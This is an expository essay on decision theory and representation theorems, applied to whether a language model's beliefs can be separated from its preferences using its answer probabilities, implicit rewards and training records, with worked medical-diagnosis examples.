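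Savage gets from an ordering of events to numerical probabilities by assuming that the agent can divide the states as finely as it likes. In effect, the observer can compare the illness with sets of tickets from a thousand-ticket lottery in which the agent considers each ticket equally likely to win. If the agent would rather bet on the illness than on 599 tickets, but prefers 601 tickets to the illness, its credence in the illness lies between 0.599 and 0.601. Finer lotteries narrow the range to a single number. Once every event has a probability, each act is a lottery over outcomes. If the agent is indifferent between an outcome and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, that outcome has a utility of 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

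The result is a single probability function and a utility function, unique apart from its zero and unit, that together give expected utilities reproducing the agent's whole ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention a 2018 proof by Gaifman and Liu that reaches essentially the same conclusion with only two constant acts. Fishburn, in *Subjective Expected Utility*, reviews many other theories of this type and discusses how axioms that simplify the mathematics relate to the structure of realistic decisions.

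In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann gave a shorter derivation by including known chances from the start. Their gambles combine a roulette wheel, whose chances everyone knows, with a horse race, whose chances are a matter of opinion. Choices between gambles on the wheel alone reveal the agent's utilities, because the agent already knows the chances. Choices between gambles on the wheel and gambles on the race then reveal its credences. This method also assumes that the agent ranks the roulette gambles the same way whichever horse wins.

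Helzner applies a related idea to softmax choices. Suppose the best prize is worth 1 and the worst 0. When an agent chooses between the two prizes, the log-odds of choosing the best are 1/β, where β is the temperature. If the agent chooses it 88% of the time, 1/β is about 2. Suppose the agent then chooses between the worst prize for certain and a bet that pays the best prize if a patient is ill and the worst otherwise. The log-odds of taking the bet are p/β, where p is the agent's probability that the patient is ill. If the agent takes the bet 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1, so p is about 0.5. Helzner proves that, with K possible outcomes, choices involving at least K sufficiently different lotteries with known chances determine the utilities and the temperature. The proof holds for exact choice probabilities, but realistic samples of choices under uncertainty separate beliefs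 from utilities poorly.

### Why one set of answers is not enough

A language model's probabilities for Yes and No are its probabilities of choosing each of two acts. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, the log-odds are 1.386, which equals the difference in expected utility divided by β. The credence, the two stakes and β are all unknown, and this one equation can't determine them. Adding the answer Unsure provides a second log-odds but also two new unknown utilities, one for each state. Each further answer also adds one equation and two unknowns, so there are always more unknowns than equations.

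Savage's method also requires outcomes that could occur in any state, and the outcomes of these answers do not meet that requirement. A correct Yes and a missed diagnosis can each occur only if the patient is ill. The model would have to rank an act that leads to a missed diagnosis in every state, including the states where there is no illness to miss, and no answer to the question does that. The question also doesn't include a bet on a lottery ticket that the observer could compare with the illness.

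According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many theorists deny that a rational agent must have complete preferences. Most follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the agent's preferences can be extended to a complete, coherent ranking. A model's answer to one medical question determines almost none of this ranking, and the rest can be completed coherently in many ways, with different credences in the illness.

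### When a prize is worth more in one state

Even the whole ranking would not uniquely determine the agent's probabilities and utilities if its utility is state-dependent, meaning that the utility scale differs between states of the world. For example, money may be worth less to someone who is seriously ill.

Take two agents with different credences and different stakes:

| Credence in illness | Gain from Yes if ill | Gain from Yes if well | Credence × gain, ill | Credence × gain, well | Expected gain |
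|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +6 | −1 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | +2.4 | −1.6 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 |

At β = 1, both agents answer Yes with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)), or 0.599. If β is about 0.289, both answer Yes with probability 0.8, as the medical model does. The agent with a credence of 0.2 thinks the illness is unlikely but treats a missed diagnosis as six times as bad as a false alarm, while the agent with a credence of 0.5 treats it as only 1.5 times as bad.

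Other answers would not distinguish them. Suppose the model could also refer the patient for a test, and that for the 0.2 agent this is better than No by 3 if the patient is ill and worse by 0.2 if the patient is well. The expected gain is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.44. To get the other agent's utilities, multiply by 0.4 if the patient is ill and by 1.6 if the patient is well. The gains become 1.2 and −0.32, and the expected gain is again 0.44. In general, any credence p′ that gives every state some probability will reproduce the behaviour of credence p with

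u′(a,θ) = u(a,θ) p(θ|x) / p′(θ|x)

because p′u′ = pu in every state. Choices depend only on the product of probability and utility difference. A softmax over any set of acts, however rich, has the same probabilities for both agents.

Savage obtains a unique probability by considering only representations in which an outcome has the same utility in every state. If the 0.2 agent values a £100 prize at 1 in both states, the 0.5 agent must value it at 0.4 when the patient is ill and 1.6 when the patient is well, so Savage's restriction excludes the 0.5 agent. The choices themselves give no reason to exclude it, because both agents rank acts the same way. If one satisfies Savage's axioms, the other does too. The axioms require that £100 be better than £50 in every state, which is true for both agents, but they don't test whether £100 is worth as much in one state as in another.

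Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) with an example about currencies. In a simplified version, a dollar buys 100 yen in the first of two states of the world and 150 yen in the second. An agent is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first state and winning a dollar in the second. If dollars have the same value in both states, the agent gives each state a probability of 0.5. But the agent is also indifferent between 100 yen in the first state and 150 yen in the second, since those are the same prizes. If yen have the same value in both states, then 100p = 150(1 − p), and the agent gives the first state a probability of 0.6. Savage's theorem gives a unique probability once we assume which currency has constant value, but the agent's choices don't show which one does.

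The ambiguity has limits. For an observer with the full ranking, rescaling cannot reverse which answer the agent favours in a given state, because it multiplies utilities only by positive numbers, although changing the reference model could reverse the apparent preference. Partial knowledge of the stakes also narrows the range of possible credences. The odds of illness, multiplied by the ratio of the stake in a missed diagnosis to the stake in a false alarm, must equal 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. If a missed diagnosis is at least as bad as a false alarm and at most ten times as bad, the credence lies between 0.13 and 0.6.

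### Asking about hypothetical probabilities

The economist Edi Karni and several co-authors have looked for additional evidence that would restore uniqueness. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, by Karni and Schmeidler, presents axioms for state-dependent preferences within Savage's framework. The probabilities in the resulting representation are not unique, so Karni and Schmeidler give reasons from economic theory for choosing one.

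Another approach is to ask how the agent would choose if the states had stipulated probabilities. Wakker (1987), in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, credits Karni, Schmeidler and Vind with showing in 1983 that these hypothetical preferences, together with actual ones, uniquely determine the agent's probabilities. The two agents in the table show why this might work. If both are told to suppose that half of such patients are ill, the expected gain from Yes rises to 2.5 for the agent with stakes of +6 and −1, and its probability of Yes at β = 1 rises from 0.599 to 0.924. Nothing changes for the agent with stakes of +2.4 and −1.6, because its credence was already 0.5.

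The test works only if the agent adopts the stipulated credence and keeps its utilities unchanged. Otherwise, its hypothetical choices still depend on the product of an unknown credence and unknown stakes. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) makes the related objection that the 1983 system depends on an arbitrarily chosen auxiliary probability and so does not guarantee a unique result. Karni and Schmeidler designed a different system that does guarantee one. In it, the agent ranks hypothetical lotteries over combinations of a state and a prize, much like Ramsey's gambles in which a coin decides whether the patient is ill. These rankings directly compare utilities across states, which ordinary choices do not reveal. But the choices are imaginary, since nobody can offer an agent a real lottery over whether a particular patient already has a disease.

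### Jeffrey and Bolker

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) avoids constant prizes. In his theory, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and an agent ranks propositions by how welcome the news of their truth would be. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The agent values whole situations, such as "the model says Yes and the patient is ill", so Jeffrey doesn't have to assume that a prize is worth the same in every state.

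The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out how much the ranking determines. Set the zero of desirability at the value of learning nothing new. If a probability P and a desirability D represent the ranking, so do

P′(A) = P(A) (1 + c D(A)) and D′(A) = D(A) / (1 + c D(A))

for any number c that keeps 1 + c D(A) positive for every proposition A. The new probabilities still add up, because P(A) D(A) adds up across exclusive propositions in the same way as P(A). The ranking is unchanged because D′ rises whenever D does. If desirabilities have no upper or lower bound, c must be 0 and the probability is unique. If they are bounded, there is a whole family of pairs.

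Suppose an agent gives illness a probability of 0.45 and a desirability of −0.55, and good health a probability of 0.55 and a desirability of 0.45. The probability-weighted average desirability is zero, as required. With c = −0.5, which is permissible if no proposition has a desirability of 2 or more, the probability of illness becomes 0.574 and its desirability −0.431. Both descriptions give the agent the same preferences, but illness is less likely than good health in the first and more likely in the second.

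Exact choice probabilities would help more here than in the state-dependent case. Bolker's result concerns a ranking, whereas a softmax over desirabilities also reveals the relative sizes of the differences between them. If learning nothing new is worth 0, health 0.45 and illness −0.55, then 0.45 is the only probability of illness that satisfies the averaging rule. This assumes that the softmax acts on D, not D′. It also requires the model's choices between items of news, such as learning that the patient is ill and learning nothing, which a distribution over Yes and No does not contain.

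Jeffrey's theory also gives probabilities to the agent's own acts. Isaac Levi objected that an agent deciding what to do cannot sensibly have credences about those acts, while Elliott, in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, argues that it can. Even if Elliott is right, the model's 0.8 is the chance that the sampling program produces Yes, rather than the model's credence that it will answer Yes. Such a credence would be a prediction, and it could be mistaken.

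### Does the representation describe the agent?

If an agent satisfies all of Savage's axioms, and we somehow know that its utilities don't depend on the state, Savage's theorem gives a single probability function. In *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000), Lyle Zynda asked whether this shows that the agent has those degrees of belief. He replaced each probability p with a number b = 9p + 1, so that impossible propositions get 1 and certain ones get 10. An agent with these degrees of belief can rank acts by weighting each utility by (b − 1)/9, and it then makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser with probabilities p. But its degrees of belief are not probabilities. If illness has a probability of 0.2 and good health 0.8, for example, the agent's degrees of belief in them are 2.8 and 8.2, which add up to 11 instead of 1.

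Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic without being one. In another example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but doesn't change his preferences. He now believes that a certain act would endanger Irene Adler and wants her to be in danger, yet he still prefers the act that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and desires, because it takes only his preferences as input.

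Meacham and Weisberg answer that a defender who calls such a mind impossible is adding a psychological assumption to the theorem. If any such assumption is an empirical claim that people's beliefs and desires match the theorem's functions, the evidence is against it. People will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer, and psychologists' rival theories predict choices better than expected utility does, though Meacham and Weisberg acknowledge that some researchers still defend expected utility. If the assumption is a definition of "belief" and "utility", it is safe from this evidence but uninteresting until someone shows that the defined quantities are what we ordinarily mean by those words. They warn that utility could become "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out". This fairly describes an implicit reward, which is what remains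 of the policy after dividing by the reference model.

Realists can appeal to inference to the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes suggest that this favours reading the expected-utility representation as uncovering the beliefs and desires behind an agent's preferences. The argument has some force against Zynda's numbers from 1 to 10, which need a more awkward decision rule to produce the same choices. It is much weaker against the agents with credences of 0.2 and 0.5, because both follow the same rule. Preferring the agent whose utilities are constant across states would be reasonable for some prizes, such as money over a short period, but there is no obvious constant to appeal to for missed diagnoses and false alarms.

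Zynda responded by counting as real only what all the representations share, such as which of two events the agent thinks is more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that this discards too much. An agent decides quickly whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on a president being an alien, but more slowly between two equally absurd claims about two politicians, presumably because the gap in credence is smaller. State-dependent utility is a further problem for Zynda's response, because rescaling the stakes can change even the order of the probabilities. An agent with a credence of 0.2 in illness thinks health is more likely, but the same choices fit a credence of 0.7 in illness.

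David Christensen proposed a norm to connect belief and preference. If an agent is more confident of B than of A, it should prefer winning a prize on B to winning the same prize on A. Meacham and Weisberg show that this norm doesn't single out probabilities either. Their counterexample, 1/(1 − p) − 2, turns credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 into −0.75, 0 and 3, which keeps their order, so the agent still obeys the norm. The norm also requires the prize to be equally valuable whether it comes with A or with B, which is in doubt when utilities may depend on the state.

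For language models, Wilder takes a more practical view. An agent with sufficiently coherent preferences must act as if it had some probability measure, and "we can call that probability measure their belief". Taken alone, this is the kind of definition that Meacham and Weisberg find uninteresting. But Wilder adds an empirical test of whether the label is useful. Knowing a system's beliefs and goals should help us predict what it will do next. A system can pass this test even if none of its internal states resembles a human belief. Passing would not necessarily determine a single credence, however. We would predict the same choices among acts for the agents with credences of 0.2 and 0.5, unless something changed one factor of the product but not the other.

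Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, also accepts that a probability constructed from preferences need not be the agent's credence. He avoids this problem by reversing the usual order, starting from probability and deriving norms for preference. Because the derivation runs in that direction, an agent with known credences can use the norms to choose, but an observer can't use them to infer the agent's credences from its choices.

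## Using the training record to fix the reference model

Developers of a language model usually have information that an observer of its choices lacks. They can keep the pretrained model, the reward they used afterwards and the weight β on the penalty for diverging from the reference model. They could use these records to choose one split, with the pretrained model's probabilities as the belief part and β times the log-ratio of the finished model's probabilities to the pretrained model's as the preference part.

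### The case for the pretrained model

Suppose the pretrained model gives Yes a probability of 0.6 for the patient. Developers tune it at β = 1 with a reward that is 0.981 higher for Yes than for No, and training reaches its optimum, so the finished model gives Yes a probability of 0.8. Many splits reproduce 0.8, but only the one with a reference probability of 0.6 and a reward difference of 0.981 matches what the developers did.

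The two phases of training also seem to correspond to belief and preference. The pretraining penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If Yes follows notes like these in 60% of texts, the average penalty is 0.673 for a prediction of 0.6 and 0.778 for a prediction of 0.8. This penalty does not reward a model for favouring an answer because it is pleasant or useful. Later training does score answers for such qualities, so it is natural to count the changes it makes as preference.

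A reference model taken from the training record can turn out to be wrong, unlike one chosen after training. Together with the recorded reward, it predicts the finished model's probabilities, and developers can check that prediction.

At the optimum, β times the log-ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the reference model's recovers the training reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Rewards for single tokens can be recovered only up to potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this limit on recovering rewards to a 2002 proof by the econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar.

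The implicit reward is the log-ratio multiplied by the recorded β, so a large change in probability can correspond to a small reward. Liu and colleagues found that DPO training reduced the probability of the end-of-text token more than that of any other common token. They point out that a log-ratio of −10 means the probability fell by a factor of about 22,000. At β = 0.01, the same log-ratio is an implicit reward of only −0.1.

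### When training stops short of the optimum

In the earlier example, where the run stopped at 0.7, the log-ratio gave less than half of the reward gap the developers used. Training changes some answers much more than others, so the gaps do not all shrink by the same proportion. If they did, the error would be harmless, since it would amount to a larger β.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tuned two models of about 7 billion parameters on 64,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored, and kept the checkpoint that did best on held-out pairs. For the Mistral model at β = 0.1, the log-ratio was higher for GPT-4's preferred answer in 71.8% of held-out pairs, while the model's own probability was higher for that answer in only 49.5%. Dividing by the recorded reference thus revealed a known preference that the raw probabilities did not show. At β = 0.005, where the model could move further from its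 reference, the two figures were 76.6% and 70.4%.

This supports using the training record, although we should expect some success because DPO trains the log-ratio to match such choices. The log-ratio still misranked about a quarter of the new pairs.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at where log-ratios go wrong. They trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, using the same comparisons and loss. An implicit reward model scores an answer by its log-ratio, while an explicit one applies a linear function to the network's internal representation of the whole answer.

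In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed, which training favoured, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model ranked these perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked them all correctly, but the implicit models got only about 2% right. Anyone who took the implicit models' log-ratios on the paraphrases as the model's preferences would have concluded that training had favoured disagreement.

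In a simplified medical example, the reference model gives "Yes" and "No" probabilities of 0.3 each, and "Ill" and "Healthy" 0.2 each. Training compares only "Yes" with "No", and it raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1.

| Answer | Reference | After training | Implicit reward, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.300 | 0.615 | 0.718 |
| No | 0.300 | 0.083 | −1.282 |
| Ill | 0.200 | 0.151 | −0.282 |
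| Healthy | 0.200 | 0.151 | −0.282 |

The raters favoured a diagnosis of illness, but the log-ratio is no higher for "Ill" than for "Healthy". Razin and colleagues prove that this happens with one-token answers if the network's internal representations stay fixed. The implicit model then remains at 50% accuracy on tokens that never appeared in training. With longer answers its accuracy can fall below chance, because raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of words that could replace it, including its synonyms.

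They then trained on ordinary preference data, using six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each kind of reward model picked the better answer.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
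| Mathematics | New pairs from the same set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another set of mathematics pairs | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on chat, the implicit models did better than the explicit ones on mathematics and code. But their failures on reworded answers are a serious problem for recovering a reward, because a reward for agreeing or for a correct diagnosis should stay the same when the wording changes. Using a different reference model is unlikely to solve this problem, since the gap between the two kinds of model remained when Razin and colleagues removed the reference from the implicit reward.

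### Reconstructing a reward that researchers chose

Another way to test recovery is to train a model with a chosen reward and then try to infer that reward from its outputs. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this with two small models, Pythia 70M and Pythia 410M. The reward came from a toxicity classifier and was higher for less toxic text. After tuning each model, they used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a new reward that scored the tuned model's non-toxic outputs above toxic outputs from before tuning.

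The reconstructed rewards classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. They were slightly more accurate than the original reward, so they can't be exact copies of it. The fitting procedure also used information about which sentences were toxic, so it had the direction of the reward from the start.

A second test was to tune new models with the reconstructed reward. In the smaller model, this lowered the rate of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, about as much as the original reward, which lowered it to 6.7%. In the larger model, the rate fell from 23.7% to 22.3% with the reconstruction and to 22.2% with the original, but the original reward had so little effect there that matching it is weak evidence that the reconstruction works.

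But many rewards could do that job. The fitting produced one reward in each of 60 rounds. Eight of those for the smaller model had similarly high scores (above 0.80 on F1, which combines precision and recall) but assigned different values to toxic and non-toxic text. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose among plausible rewards, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know which reward the model has. A follow-up, *Learning from Failures* (2025), includes failures in the fitting objective and claims to narrow the range of plausible rewards.

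*IR³* (2026) uses the earlier model as its baseline. It mixes one answer from the tuned model with several from the baseline and trains a reward network to pick out the tuned model's answer. Suppose each model gave one answer, and one answer is Yes and the other No. If the probability of Yes is 0.6 under the baseline and 0.8 under the tuned model, the odds that the tuned model wrote Yes are 0.8 × 0.4 to 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.32 to 0.12. The logarithm of those odds is 0.981, the familiar log-ratio. A perfect network would therefore learn the implicit reward for whatever baseline the researchers supplied. *IR³* doesn't claim to recover the exact training reward.

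### Several stages and several possible bases

Assistants usually go through more than one stage after pretraining. If π₀ is the pretrained model, π₁ the model after it has learned from example answers and π₂ the model after reward training, then

log(π₂/π₀) = log(π₁/π₀) + log(π₂/π₁)

Suppose the pretrained, middle and finished models give Yes probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The log-odds of Yes fall by 1.792 in the first stage and rise by 0.981 in the second, a total change of −0.811. The inferred preference is therefore for No if the pretrained model is the reference and for Yes if the middle model is. These two cases were separate rows in the earlier table of references, but a single training history can contain both.

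The reward stages' total contribution has no natural unit, because each stage contributes its reward divided by its own β. A reward gap of 0.981 at β = 1 causes the same shift as a gap of 0.0981 at β = 0.1. Expressing the total as a single reward requires choosing one β for the whole training history.

Sometimes the reference in the objective is a different model rather than an earlier version of the one being trained. Liu and colleagues tuned a Mistral model with a stronger relative, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, as its reference. Its best score on an instruction-following test was 20.25, compared with 16.25 when the reference was the starting model itself. A Tulu model also improved slightly, from 10.46 to 11.17, with a much larger Llama 3 model as its reference, even though the two models divide text into different tokens.

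When the reference used in training is not the starting model, the training record contains two candidates for the reference model. Suppose the starting model gives Yes a probability of 0.6, the outside reference gives it 0.9, and the training reward favours Yes over No by 0.981, with β = 1. The optimal tuned model then gives Yes a probability of 0.96. Subtracting the outside reference's log-odds from the tuned model's recovers the reward difference of 0.981, but subtracting the starting model's gives 2.77. Recovering the reward therefore requires the outside reference, which may have nothing to do with what the tuned model ever believed.

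The stage that uses example answers poses a further problem, because it has no recorded reward. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that it learns one anyway. They start from an objective that matches the examples while penalising departures from the base model. For one measure of mismatch, this reduces to raising the average of

β log π(y|x) − β log π_ref(y|x)

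over the example answers, apart from terms that stay constant during training. The reference term doesn't depend on the model in training, so it is constant too, and what remains is ordinary fine-tuning on examples. But the same cancellation would occur with any other reference. The training procedure is identical whichever one we subtract, and so it can't single out the pretrained model. Wang and colleagues also assume that the starting model is already optimal for some unknown initial reward. That assumption costs nothing, because every model is optimal for a constant reward with itself as the reference.

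The researchers tested the theory's advice about training. Because the reference term does not keep the model close to its base, they lowered the learning rate to do so. After later DPO training, Mistral's win rate on one benchmark rose from 15.6% to 21.5%. This result is useful, but no experiment compared the implicit reward with a known reward.

The choice of training algorithm also affects the inferred reward. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on example answers, using either ordinary next-token training or a method that added a term linking each token's probability to the value of the text after it and used some of the model's own samples. They then checked whether the reward extracted from each model tracked the quality of its outputs.

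On summaries, the rank correlation between the reward in the model's logits and word overlap with a human summary was 0.64 for the second method and −0.05 for ordinary training. On school mathematics, the correlations with correctness were 0.17 and −0.02. Wulfmeier and colleagues had no true reward to compare with, so these figures measure how useful the rewards are, not whether either method recovered the true one. They suggest that training on the same examples can leave quite different rewards in a model's logits, depending on the method.

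### Facts that appear as reward

The proposed split treats everything learned after pretraining as preference, including facts. Suppose a model's pretraining text ends in June, and the Reds play the Blues in a cup final in July. When asked who won, the pretrained model gives the Reds a probability of 0.7 and the Blues 0.3, because the Reds were the favourites. After developers fine-tune it on match reports, it gives the Blues 0.97.

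At β = 1, the implicit reward for naming the Blues exceeds that for naming the Reds by

log(0.97/0.3) − log(0.03/0.7) = 4.32

The finished model's output is far better explained by its having learned that the Blues won than by the proposed split. On that split, the model still believes that the Blues probably lost but has a strong preference, of about 4.32, for saying that they won. Under Bayes' rule, the same number can instead measure the strength of evidence. Evidence 75 times as likely if the Blues won as if they lost would raise a credence of 0.3 to 0.97, and the natural log of 75 is about 4.32.

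If the developers had been Blues supporters who rewarded that answer, they could have produced the same probabilities. The training record helps here because it shows whether the model learned from match reports or from the supporters' scores. Developers could then use the checkpoint saved after training on the match reports as the reference model. But a typical set of example answers teaches facts, tone and format together, so no checkpoint separates them.

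Reward training can teach facts too. Suppose doctors score the medical model's answers after the patients' test results arrive. A right answer earns 2 points more than a wrong one, whether it is Yes or No, and 74.5% of patients with notes like these turn out to be ill. The average reward for Yes is therefore higher than for No by 2 × 0.745 − 2 × 0.255 = 0.98. At β = 1, training on this reward raises the probability of Yes from the reference model's 0.6 to 0.8.

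The doctors rewarded accurate answers, whether Yes or No, so the gap of 0.98 depends on both the value of a right answer and the frequency of the illness. The proposed split treats the whole gap as a preference for Yes, although the model may have learned that patients like this one are usually ill. An exactly recovered training reward can therefore still contain information about the world, and we can't tell whether a change was in belief, preference or both just from knowing that it came from a reward stage.

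### From likely text to likely truth

Turning the pretrained model's 0.6 for the word Yes into a credence about the patient requires knowing how writers use the word. Let p be the credence that the patient is ill, a the rate at which writers say Yes about ill patients and b the rate at which they say it about healthy ones. A model that predicted the text from these would give

π₀(Yes|x) = p a + (1 − p) b

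If a = 0.95 and b = 0.2, a probability of 0.6 corresponds to a credence of 0.53. If writers miss many cases but never raise a false alarm, with a = 0.7 and b = 0, the same probability corresponds to a credence of 0.86. The pretraining penalty is the same in both cases. The rates a and b depend on the writers' aims, so the supposed belief part contains other people's preferences.

Format causes a similar problem. A pretrained model may well continue the patient's notes instead of answering the question. Suppose it gives Yes 0.01 and No 0.005, with the rest going to other text, while the finished model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The log-ratios are 4.38 for Yes and 3.69 for No. Most of each log-ratio reflects the finished model's tendency to answer questions, and only the difference of 0.69 concerns which answer it gives. Restricting the comparison to Yes and No removes this effect, but the reference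 then depends on how the pretrained model divides probability between two continuations to which it gave a total of only 0.015.

### What would make the reference a belief

When a single reward stage came close to its optimum, the training history is a good reason to adopt a convention for choosing the reference model. Developers who agree on the checkpoint and β will calculate the same split between belief and preference, which shows how that stage changed the model. But the split need not describe the model's current beliefs, because the convention is based on its past training.

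Suppose two developers train networks that end up with identical weights. One started from a model that gave Yes a probability of 0.6 and rewarded Yes, while the other started from a model that gave Yes 0.9 and rewarded No. The convention assigns the two networks different beliefs and opposite preferences, although they will respond identically to every future prompt. This can't be right if a belief is a present state that helps to cause behaviour. Someone who thinks the meaning of an internal state depends on its origin could accept the difference, but would have to argue for that view separately.

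In practice, different training histories are unlikely to produce identical weights, so a history can still be evidence about what a finished model believes. To use it that way, developers would need grounds for three further claims. First, the earlier model's word probabilities correspond to a credence about the patient, once corrected for how people write. Second, later training left that credence alone, or developers can separate what that training taught from what it favoured. Third, the finished model still has the credence, which it may not, because training overwrites the same weights and doesn't keep a separate copy of the earlier model.

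Researchers can look for such an estimate in the network's internal states or test for its effects on behaviour. If the finished model combines a credence of 0.6 with a trained leaning towards Yes, new test results for the patient should change the credence, while a new penalty for false alarms should change only the value of each answer.

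## Varying the evidence and the stakes separately

We are assuming that a test result will change only the medical model's credence, and that a penalty will change only the value of its answers. Economists call each assumption an exclusion restriction because it rules out one of the two ways a change could affect a choice.

If both restrictions hold, an experimenter can change the evidence in the prompt and observe a change in the answers that comes from belief alone. This is more than the experimenter could learn from any single distribution over Yes and No, but it still isn't enough to determine the credence.

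Yamin and colleagues assume in their tests that preferences can depend on the action and the state but not on the prompt. They present this assumption partly as a convention, because an agent whose preferences varied with the notes in a way that tracked the illness would behave just like an agent with beliefs about the illness. They therefore choose to count as belief whatever part of the agent's behaviour predicts who is ill.

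### An additive model of the log-odds

Let e stand for the evidence in the prompt and s for the stakes. The simplest model that respects both restrictions is

log-odds of Yes = a(e) + b(s)

Here a(e) is the log-odds of the model's credence that the patient is ill, and b(s) is the leaning towards Yes under those stakes. Suppose the experimenter writes two versions of the notes and two statements about costs, with a = (0, 2) and b = (−1, 1). The four prompts then give these log-odds:

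| | False alarms costly | Missed diagnoses costly |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | −1 | 1 |
| Strong evidence | 1 | 3 |

The four totals correspond to probabilities of Yes of 0.27, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.95. The experimenter sees only these totals, and a = (1, 3) with b = (−2, 0) produces the same ones. Adding any number to both values of a and subtracting it from both values of b leaves the table unchanged.

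On either reading, the stronger evidence raises the log-odds of the credence by 2, which multiplies the odds of illness by about 7.4. The experimenter can compare this factor with the known accuracy of the test to see whether the model overreacts to the evidence. But the credences themselves differ, at 0.50 and 0.88 on the first reading and 0.73 and 0.95 on the second. Testing more versions of the notes or the stakes wouldn't show which reading is right, because the same constant could still move between a and b.

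The additive form follows from maximising expected utility with some random error. If a missed diagnosis is r times as bad as a false alarm, an agent that maximises expected utility says Yes when the odds of illness exceed 1/r, that is, when the log-odds of illness plus log r is above zero. Suppose the agent judges that sum with a random error that follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one. Its log-odds of saying Yes are then the sum divided by the scale of the error. So b(s) is log r, and the two readings of the table give different values of r. With the higher stakes, a missed diagnosis is 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm on the first reading and equally bad on the second. State-dependent utility allows this trade between credence and stakes.

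Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use a working version of this model:

log-odds of acting = α + κ [log-odds of z − log-odds of τ]

where z is the model's belief, τ is the credence at which the prompt tells it to start acting, κ is its sensitivity to the difference between them, and α is a leaning that the instructions don't account for. Stating the threshold in the prompt makes τ known. It doesn't remove the free constant, since raising α by 1 has the same effect as raising the log-odds of every belief by 1/κ.

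### Anchors

The experimenter can resolve the remaining ambiguity by taking the belief part or the preference part as known in one case, which serves as an anchor. One way to anchor belief is to replace the notes with a statement that a fair coin decided whether this patient came from a group of ill people or a group of healthy people. If the model accepts the description, its credence is 0.5 and a = 0. Under the stakes with heavily penalized false alarms, log-odds of −1 would then support the first reading of the table, and −2 the second.

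The alternative is to anchor preference with neutral stakes, by telling the model that both kinds of error are equally bad and setting b = 0. This is riskier because a model that training has pushed towards Yes may still lean towards Yes whatever stakes the prompt describes. Setting b = 0 assumes there is no such leaning, and whether there is one was the original question. The coin measures this leaning, but only if it is the same for a patient picked by a coin as for a patient with real notes.

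The table also assumed a temperature of 1. With an unknown temperature β, the model becomes

log-odds of Yes = [a(e) + b(s)] / β

and a difference of 2 between the rows could be a change in belief of 1 (at β = 0.5) or of 4 (at β = 2). Starting from a credence of 0.5, strong evidence would bring it to 0.73 in the one case and 0.98 in the other. A second anchor settles this. Suppose the prompt says that the patient was drawn at random from ten people, nine of whom are ill. The log-odds of illness are then log 9, or 2.20. If the model's log-odds of Yes are higher by 2.20 than with the coin, β is 1, and if they are higher by only 1.10, β is 2.

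### The built-in test, and when it misleads

The additive model can fail, which makes it more useful than a formula that would fit any data. It requires the interaction term to be zero. This term is the sum of the two entries on the table's main diagonal minus the sum of the other two, which here is −1 + 3 − 1 − 1 = 0. A value well away from zero would mean that the effect of the evidence depends on the stakes.

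An expected-utility softmax can satisfy both exclusion restrictions and still produce a nonzero interaction, because it multiplies credences by stakes. A nonzero interaction therefore doesn't show that either restriction is false. For example, suppose an agent has β = 1. Under equal stakes, the utility of Yes is 1 higher than that of No if the patient is ill and 1 lower if the patient is well. Under unequal stakes, it is 3 higher if the patient is ill and still 1 lower if the patient is well.

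| Credence in illness | Equal stakes | Unequal stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

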